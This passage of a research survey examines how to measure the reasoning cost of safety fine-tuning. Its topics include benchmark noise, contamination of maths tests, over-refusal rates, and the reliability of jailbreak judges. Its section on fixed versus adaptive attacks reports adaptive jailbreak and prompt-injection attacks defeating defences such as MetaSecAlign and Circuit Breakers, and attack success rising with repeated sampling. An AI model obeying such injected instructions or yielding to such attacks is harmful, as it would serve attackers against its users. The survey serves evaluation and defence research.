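In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, so V_questions is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Pairing reduces the remaining variance, so the two techniques work well together. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or repeated answers alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

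Sixty-four answers to each of 30 questions are not 1,920 independent results. At 40% accuracy, assuming independence would give a standard error of 1.1 points, but the true standard error is nearly 9 points if the model solves some questions every time and the rest never. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, may not reduce the total variance. In a true-or-false version of the same example, Miller shows that it triples V_questions to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with one ordinary answer per question. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that repeating a greedy test gives a standard deviation of zero, which does not measure the precision of the score.

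### Seeds, hardware and new training runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models repeatedly with different random seeds. R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 52.3% on AIME24, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The standard deviation on MATH500 was 0.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as AIME.

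AIME24 scores vary less when each question is answered more times. With eight answers per question, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found that scores still varied by about 2 to 6 points between evaluations. With 32 answers, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. GPQA needs less repetition, since its standard deviation over eight repeats was under 2 points in *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026).

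Scores also depend on the hardware and software used for testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical tests on five computing clusters, and AIME24 scores differed by up to 6 points for R1-Distill-7B and 8 for a smaller model. Changing the evaluation software lowered s1.1-7B's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. A researcher who copies the starting model's score from another paper could therefore report a safety tax that comes entirely from differences in hardware or software. Retesting the starting model alongside the trained ones is much safer.

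Test scores also vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 1,000-question test had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reports a deviation of only 0.3 points over three runs of its own method, so run-to-run variation has to be measured for each training recipe. Published error bars may also be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

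### When a lower score is not lost ability

A model can fail a test problem that it is still able to solve. Its solutions may get longer and hit the token limit before reaching an answer, or safety training may change how it writes the final answer, which the scoring program may then miss. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low token limits reduced accuracy and that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template. They recommend a generous limit, the correct template, and a scorer that recognises equivalent expressions instead of matching text exactly.

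Refusals of harmless questions can also look like poor reasoning. GPQA's chemistry and biology questions, for example, may resemble the harmful requests in a safety dataset. If s1.1-32B refused 5% of GPQA's questions and answered the rest as well as before, over-refusal would lower its score by about 3 points even though its reasoning was unchanged.

The hardest case to diagnose is a model that stops reasoning before it answers. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One copy trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 problems from MATH-500.

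Sheikh then trained both copies for twenty updates on everyday instructions, after which neither opened its reasoning block unprompted. When they answered freely, as in an ordinary test, their scores differed by only 9.7 points. When Sheikh opened the block for them, the difference was 35.4 points, because the copy trained on repeated solutions got only 59.3%.

Even that gap did not come from a loss of mathematical ability. Five updates of reasoning training on new problems closed 98% of it. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well. Prompting the model to continue with "Wait" closed only 41% of the gap, so a model may still have an ability that prompting fails to restore.

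DirectRefusal might cause a similar loss, because every example trains the model on the same one-line thought. A researcher could easily test this conjecture by giving the damaged model a few updates on harmless examples of long reasoning, then measuring accuracy again. They would also have to repeat the safety test, since the repair might weaken the refusals.

The ordinary score still belongs on the frontier, because an answer is wrong for the user whether the model has forgotten the mathematics or just skipped the working. But the cause affects which remedy makes sense. In Sheikh's experiment, filling 6.25% of each batch with the old solutions kept accuracy at 91.5%, compared with 59.3% without them. This kind of replay might do well in safety comparisons for the same reason, by keeping the model writing out its working.

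Researchers can separate these causes by sorting wrong answers into refusals, cut-off solutions, missing or unreadable answers, and completed solutions with the wrong result. Only the last group directly suggests worse reasoning, and even there the length of the working is worth checking.

### Memorised questions in Qwen2.5

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the first part of each question and asking them to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a MATH-500 question word for word and then answered it correctly. The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given its first 60%.

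| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The sharp drop on tests newer than the model is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older ones. However, a model can complete some questions exactly without having memorised them. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of LiveMathBench, presumably because a short ending can be easy to guess.

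Most studies in the earlier sections used Qwen models, often with MATH-500 or AIME24 as a reasoning test. Wu and colleagues tested the 7B versions, so their results don't show how much of MATH-500 the 32B model behind s1.1-32B had memorised. That model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family, so it seems likely to have memorised some of it.

Wu and colleagues were responding to the finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. To test whether recall explained this, they wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. When they trained on those problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. This supports the contamination explanation, but the new task also differed from MATH-500 in content and used a reward with partial credit.

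*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became more confident in the answers to MATH-500 questions while its predictions of the full text got worse. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower scores on contaminated questions by scaling specific neurons in those layers. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5.

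Others doubt that contamination explains everything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that its models were already strong on some tasks with no sign of contamination, and argues that this prior skill also affects how they respond to training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third explanation, that the training algorithm amplifies Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code, and considers the question open. This dispute over why random rewards work doesn't cast doubt on the evidence from the completed questions, which is the main reason to be careful with MATH-500 as a measure of safety tax.

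### Can a detector clear a test?

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so many detectors look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour, such as unusually high confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a question the model has seen above one it hasn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

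Supervised training on test questions with worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score by 8.82 points over clean training. The best contamination detector initially reached an AUROC of 89%. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean data then weakened every detector's signal, but the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than one with no contamination at either stage. When an already advanced reasoning model was contaminated in its final stage of training, most detectors did little better than guessing.

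A positive result is therefore useful, but a negative one can't show that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. A test written after the model's training data were collected gives much better assurance.

### How recall can distort a frontier

Contamination need not change the ranking of methods. If every method preserves the memorised answers equally well, the measured losses shrink but stay in the same order. The ranking can change when safety training affects recall and reasoning differently.

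Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test and solves 80% of new questions. Safety training with method P leaves recall intact but lowers accuracy on new questions to 70%. Training with method Q erases the memorised answers but leaves reasoning unchanged, so the model has to solve those questions like any others.

| Model | Recall | Accuracy on new questions | Score on the contaminated test |
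|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Intact | 80 | 88 |
| Method P | Intact | 70 | 82 |
| Method Q | Erased | 80 | 80 |

P appears to have the smaller safety tax, although it is ten points worse on new questions. Q's eight-point loss is entirely lost recall.

There is experimental evidence that recall and reasoning can change separately. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the weight directions in OLMo-2-7B along which the average loss curves least. The model kept 95 to 106% of its score on logical reasoning tests and 66 to 74% on mathematics, but only 3 to 16% of its ability to recite memorised text. In one school mathematics problem, it wrote the same working as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

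Later training can also bring memorised answers back. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets into the early training data of small Qwen and Gemma models. After 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. The advantage then reappeared, usually at more than 2 points, after supervised or reinforcement learning on clean examples of the same tasks. With supervised learning it appeared only on the contaminated tests, while with reinforcement learning part of it carried over to similar tests the models had not seen.

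Neither experiment trained a model to refuse, so it is still conjecture that safety training does the same. There are reasons to expect anti-forgetting methods to differ in what they preserve, but this is also conjecture. EWC penalises changes only weakly along directions with little average curvature, which are the ones that recitation depended on in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, so it might protect logical reasoning better than recall. The opposite could happen if the developer estimates the Fisher values from memorised test questions. Replaying those questions would protect the recalled answers even more directly.

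Researchers could check this by repeating Wu and colleagues' partial-question test on every model in a sweep. They could also plot accuracy separately for questions the starting model can complete from memory and for the rest. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is how much each group's score changes under each method.

### Leaks from protection data and tuning

Even if the starting model is uncontaminated, the comparison can be unfair, because replay, EWC and gradient projection all need examples of the ability they protect. If those examples closely resemble the reasoning test, these methods will look better on it than they would on other problems. Plain safety training, early stopping and weight averaging use no such data, so the comparison may favour the first three methods.

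Removing exact copies is not enough. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared training on exact test items, on near-equivalents of them and on clean data. After the longer run, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Training data | Items covered by the near-equivalents | Held-out items from the same test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 51.2 |
| Clean | 60.4 | 59.0 |
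| Near-equivalents | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| Exact items | 99.2 | 65.6 |

The near-equivalents improved scores on the held-out items by almost 10 points more than clean data did, so keeping half of a benchmark for testing would not reveal the contamination. A better check is to take the protection data from one source, such as school algebra, and include a test from a different one, such as logic puzzles. A method that preserves performance only on the first kind of problem has preserved a narrower ability than its main score suggests.

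Choosing a strength setting by its test score also leaks information from the test, because the best score among many runs tends to be partly luck. On a test as noisy as AIME24 was for R1-Distill-7B, the best of ten equally good models would score about 10 points too high on average. That error is as large as the AIME24 loss in the SafeChain experiment.

### Which tests can still discriminate?

As of late 2026, the best test depends on the model. This table uses Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores for R1-Distill-7B. Sensitivity is √(n p(1 − p)), from the formula at the start of the section. The last column shows how often the model's predecessor, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed a question when given its first 60%.

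| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 52.3 | 2.7 | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 39.0 | 2.7 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 94.1 | 5.3 | 54.6% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 40.1 | 8.1 | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 67.3 | 12.2 | Not tested |

A loss of 0.25 in log-odds would lower an accuracy of 50% to about 44%. With one answer per question, that loss would be about 3 standard errors on OlympiadBench, 1.3 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on either AIME. OlympiadBench and Minerva Math are therefore more useful for detecting such a loss than the tests most papers report, but either could be contaminated. OlympiadBench was released before Qwen2.5, and Yan and colleagues chose Minerva Math for their contamination experiments because random rewards changed its scores so much.

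Newer models have less room to improve on MATH-500. Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 94.7% of the harder MATH-500 problems Sheikh selected, but 75.8% of 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. By the same formula, those 59 problems are about as sensitive as the 221 from MATH-500. They are also more likely to be new to the model, although models whose training data extend into 2026 may have already seen AIME 2025.

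Tests that generate new questions avoid this ageing. RandomCalculation has 1,000 problems at each length from one to twenty steps, and Qwen2.5's accuracy falls as problems get longer, at least beyond three steps. A researcher can choose a length at which the starting model is right about half the time, which gives a sensitivity of nearly 16. The test covers only arithmetic, and Merullo and colleagues found that a model can get worse at arithmetic while keeping its logical reasoning.

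*DERELAB* (2026) generates logic problems in which a general rule can have exceptions. It tested eight models on 20 fresh versions of the test, and more than 94% of the variation in scores was consistent across versions. Those runs used the easy level, so a researcher would first need to check that the starting model scores high enough for a loss to show.

For a 7B to 9B reasoning model, a sensible set of tests would combine OlympiadBench, the newest AIME with 32 answers per question, and generated problems in arithmetic and logic. If a method leads on the older tests but not on the generated ones, it may have preserved memorized answers or only some kinds of reasoning. The partial-question test would help distinguish between these two explanations.

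## Which safety tests belong on the other axis?

A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero, but nobody can use it. Its reasoning score would be low only because it refuses mathematics problems too. A model that solved those problems and refused everything else would look ideal on a plot of safety against reasoning.

A comparison of anti-forgetting methods needs three safety measurements. The refusal rate on plain harmful requests shows whether the model has learned to refuse at all. Jailbreak robustness shows whether it still refuses when someone disguises the request. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses, shows what ordinary users lose. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may refuse a plain question but answer the same one in disguise, or it may resist every disguise because it refuses anything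 containing the word "kill", including a question about killing weeds.

### When over-refusal changes the choice

In their experiments with harmful examples mixed into the user's data, Alssum and colleagues measured average over-refusal across XSTest, OR-Bench-80K and OR-Bench-Hard, three sets of harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B after training on school mathematics, with 10% of the data harmful. Lisa is an earlier safety method that, like DER, uses stored safety data.

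| Method | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 3.0 |

DER dominates LwF on attack success and accuracy alone, but only by 0.4 points on each, which for accuracy is two questions out of 500. DER also refuses almost five times as many of the harmless requests, so most developers would prefer LwF on these figures. LwF also refuses fewer harmless requests after training on film reviews (1.4% against 8.9%) and on code (2.1% against 16.1%).

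DER's buffer probably explains much of the difference. It holds only unsafe prompts paired with refusals, so every replayed example trains the model to refuse. The original safety training, by contrast, used 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Adding some of the harmless prompts to the buffer might reduce DER's over-refusal without weakening its safety, but Alssum and colleagues did not test this.

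LwF's advantage has limits. Its safety collapsed when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%, so a provider who expects heavily poisoned data would still choose DER. The over-refusal tests also use only requests that look suspicious, so a 14.4% refusal rate on them does not mean that the model refuses that share of everyday questions.

The main results of the Safety Tax experiment include no over-refusal score, so we can't tell how many harmless requests the DirectRefusal model also declines.

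### Plotting three axes

One option is to draw separate panels, such as reasoning against attack success and reasoning against over-refusal. Each run should carry the same label in every panel. Otherwise, a method can appear to do well on both safety measures when one of its models has low attack success and a different one has low over-refusal.

The other option is to set a cap on over-refusal and draw the usual frontier from the runs that meet it. For a safety floor s and a cap c, the step curve becomes

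g(s, c) = max rᵢ over runs with sᵢ ≥ s and oᵢ ≤ c,

where rᵢ, sᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning, safety and over-refusal scores of run i. In the table above, a cap of 5% leaves only LwF and plain fine-tuning. A cap of 15% admits DER, and one of 20% admits Lisa as well. Because developers will disagree about the right cap, it makes sense to draw the frontier at two or three of them, chosen before the sweep.

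Like a safety floor, a cap on over-refusal needs a margin for error. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so a measured over-refusal rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A run with a measured rate of 4% could easily have a true rate above a 5% cap.

### What the main test sets score

The sizes and scoring rules below come from Alssum and colleagues and four other papers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these sets on the same models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares the scoring systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) builds ReliableBench from HarmBench, and *MultiBreak* (2026) introduces the multi-turn benchmark of that name.

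| Test set | Requests | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful, plain or disguised | Whether the answer carries out the harmful behaviour, yes or no |
| StrongReject | Harmful, plain or disguised | Zero for a refusal, otherwise up to 1 for how specific and convincing the answer is |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful, in 44 categories | Whether the model complies or refuses |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 harmful, in 14 categories | Share of harmful answers, according to a chosen judge |
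| XSTest | 250 harmless, 200 harmful | Over-refusal on the harmless ones |
| OR-Bench | Harmless but suspicious-looking | Over-refusal |
| MultiBreak | Harmful, spread over several turns of conversation | Attack success |
| ReliableBench | The 41 HarmBench behaviours that automatic judges scored most accurately | Attack success |

A StrongReject average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers are fully harmful or that every answer is half as harmful as it could be, so it is not an attack success rate. Papers also use the name "StrongReject" for different measures, some with disguised requests and some without, so the scoring rule should appear next to the number.

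ReliableBench raises the average accuracy of automatic judges from below 60% to 70%, but it may leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise. The 70% is probably slightly too high, because the same data was used to choose the behaviours and to measure the accuracy.

Refusing is also different from being harmless. A model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning and general information, which would count as a failure on a refusal test but as safe on a harmfulness test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found higher compliance rates than harmfulness rates in all four of their models. In the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose. A method that teaches models to answer safely would score worse on SORRY-Bench than one that teaches flat refusals, even if both prevented the same harm.

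Different test sets can also give opposite results on whether training made a model safer. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it gave fewer harmful answers than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. Bach and colleagues found a similar split when they compared anti-forgetting methods on a Llama model of the same size. EWC had a lower attack success rate than plain training on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests (40.2% against 44.2%), but a higher one on HarmBench (31.0% against 27.8%). Both gaps are smaller than the reported standard deviations, so the split may be noise. The method that Bach and colleagues propose had the lowest rate on both sets, by a wide margin on HarmBench.

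Safety tests disagree beyond these cases too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Tests of the same capability mostly ranked them alike, but rankings from different refusal tests often had little or no correlation. Safety may have many parts, so the paper does not attribute this to poorly built tests. The low correlations are a reason to show each safety test separately when comparing anti-forgetting methods, before averaging any of them.

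Some safety tests include requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had based on companies' usage policies. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it counts as unsafe, so the test rewards over-refusal.

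*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that JailbreakBench has a related problem: even newer models answer some of its plain requests, possibly because updated policies no longer forbid them. A newer set, GuidedBench, includes only requests that current models refuse when asked plainly.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of disguised requests for every model. It takes little compute and is repeatable, which suits a sweep with many runs, but it covers only the attacks its makers thought to include. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack based on how a particular model responds.

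Fixed benchmarks and adaptive attacks can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested MetaSecAlign, a defence meant to stop AI agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in what they read. The attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under an adaptive search. For Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, the adaptive attack success rate on HarmBench was 100%.

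*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks were run on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, which probably raised the success rates. Even so, a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of robustness.

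These systems were built to resist attackers and anti-forgetting methods were not, so the gap may be a different size for anti-forgetting methods. The ranking might still depend on the test. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking of OGPSA and plain supervised training changed when StrongReject's fixed jailbreaks were replaced with I-GCG, which adapts its attack to each model.

A fair adaptive comparison gives the attacker the same compute, model access, number of attempts and stopping rule against every method. Researchers should also develop the attack from scratch for each method. If they develop it against the plainly trained model and reuse it on the others, the other models will look more robust than they are.

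The number of attempts matters a great deal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sampled fifty responses from Llama 2 7B to each of the 160 requests mentioned above, undisguised, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer judged harmful. An earlier study that used a different judge and one try per request had reported 31%.

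Two anti-forgetting methods can therefore have the same attack success rate after one attempt but very different rates after many. Suppose a model trained with method A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it gets any harmful request, while a model trained with method B always answers 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. Both have an attack success rate of 1% after one attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, A's rate is 63% and B's is still 1%. Reporting the rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show this difference.

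Running adaptive attacks on every model in a sweep would usually take too much compute. A researcher could instead run a fixed test on the whole sweep, then use adaptive attacks on the frontier models and a few just behind them, since some models that score slightly worse on the fixed test may be more robust to adaptive attacks.

### How judge error can separate equal methods

Automatic judges usually decide which answers are harmful, and they make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the attack success rate that a researcher observes:

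observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose two methods both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on each. If its false-positive rate is 5% on answers from the first method and 15% on answers from the second, the observed rates are

- first method: 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%
- second method: 0.9 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 22.5%

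The methods are equally safe but look nine points apart. Harmful answers are rare here, so missing some would matter much less. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the observed rate by only one point. Most models with strong safety training have low true rates of harmful answers, so false positives are usually the bigger concern.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make their rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second.

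Methods can easily differ in this way because they change how a model writes. DirectRefusal's short refusals should be easier for a judge to classify correctly than SafeChain's long discussions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites a finding that an apology at the start of an answer can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, and safety training often teaches models to apologise.

In a more extreme case, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, and some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It flagged 48.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers after training with ordinary LoRA. SafeLoRA projects LoRA's weight changes onto directions associated with safety training, and the most accurate SafeLoRA model had 5.8% of its answers flagged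 and lost one point of accuracy. SafeLoRA also kept the answers more coherent, which may explain much of the 43-point difference.

If a researcher knows the judge's error rates for a method, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This recovers 10% for both methods in the example, but the error rates are estimates. With 200 hand-checked harmless answers from each method, uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone gives the corrected rates standard errors of about 1.6 and 3.0 points. The correction can therefore remove a spurious nine-point gap, but it can't reliably detect a real gap of three or four points.

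Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses ranked strongest before correction for false positives and weakest after it.

### How reliable are the judges?

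Judges can grade the same text very differently. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to disguised harmful requests. The judges classed between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as compliant, and between 38.4% and 61.4% as something other than refusals. Three small models caused most of the spread in compliance, often because they classed harmful answers as evasive when the answers were presented as fiction or history. Without those three, the highest compliance rate was about twice the lowest.

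Agreement scores can hide this failure. Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of another model's responses as compliant, yet its labels matched the reference grader's on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers each grader puts in each class, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem at once.

Other work finds smaller differences. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), reported attack success varied by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the evaluator. In *MultiBreak*, two recent judges differed by about 30 points on each of two models. These gaps are larger than many of the safety differences between anti-forgetting methods, so rates from papers that use different judges should not be plotted together.

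Mu's results are more encouraging. On 400 human-labelled answers, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time and StrongReject's scoring rules 89.5%. JADES, the best of the six systems, reached 92.3% by splitting each request into smaller questions. The dataset came from the same group as JADES, but JADES also led on a dataset from a different group. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports 82.0% for the HarmBench classifier on a sample that deliberately included experiments with doubtful labels.

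By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do little better than chance, based on human labels for 6,642 responses. Much of the difference from the earlier findings comes from the choice of responses. The researchers included only responses that a StrongReject judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the clear refusals that make judging look easy. People rated just 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful. This result is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy over a whole test, but it raises doubts about the flagged responses, which determine a safe model's attack success rate.

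Suppose an automatic judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful. The model's true rate is about 1% if ten of them are harmful and about 4% if forty are. A person can read all 50 in an hour or two. Reading the flagged answers for each method near the frontier, along with a sample of unflagged ones to check for misses, seems more useful than adding another automatic judge, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

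### Overlap between safety training and safety tests

Safety tests can also be contaminated, by favoring models whose training data came from the same source as the test. Huang and colleagues made DirectRefusal from BeaverTails data, tested models trained on it with different BeaverTails questions, and used the BeaverTails moderation model to judge the answers. SafeChain had no such advantage, so some of the 30-point gap in harmful scores between the two datasets may be due to DirectRefusal's training questions resembling the test questions.

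It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Jiang and colleagues used the same training questions for short answers and long reasoning, and short answers still gave much better safety. Scoring both of Huang and colleagues' models on a test unrelated to either dataset would check this directly.

Alssum and colleagues avoided the most obvious overlap between training and test data by taking their safety data from WildJailbreak and testing on three other collections. But different collections can still contain nearly the same request. A stricter design holds out whole types of harm. For example, a researcher might remove every example about fraud and self-harm from the safety data, then report results for those two categories separately from the rest. If a method produces reliable refusals only in the categories it trained on, its overall score overstates how broadly it works.

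If safety training includes disguised requests, the test should also include kinds of disguise that the training left out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that training against attacks remained brittle when the examples covered too few strategies. For a fair ranking, every anti-forgetting method has to use the same held-out categories.

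### Do safety scores just measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the correlation between safety and capability scores as strong, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tests related doubts about benchmarks for AI agents. If a safety test mostly measured capability, both axes of a frontier would measure much the same thing, and the frontier would show little trade-off.

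The low correlations between refusal tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggest that these tests don't all track capability closely. If they did, they should rank models in much the same order, and often they don't. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests should measure potential harm. By that standard, greater capability can lower a model's safety score. GPT-5, for example, may be less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because it can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce.

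A correlation across many models is also weak evidence about versions of one starting model. In the Safety Tax experiment, accuracy fell as safety rose, so the safety score was measuring something besides general ability.

StrongReject can also distort a frontier because it gives higher harm scores to specific and convincing answers. A model that has lost much of its reasoning may try to answer a harmful request but give a vague or wrong answer, which scores as safer. Part of the safety tax would then appear on the plot as a safety gain. Llama Guard's mistakes on single-letter replies instead made damaged models look less safe.

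Sorting the answers into refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent ones would separate real gains in safety from losses of ability. If a method lowers attack success and increases incoherent answers while refusals and safe answers stay level, the apparent gain in safety is a loss of ability.
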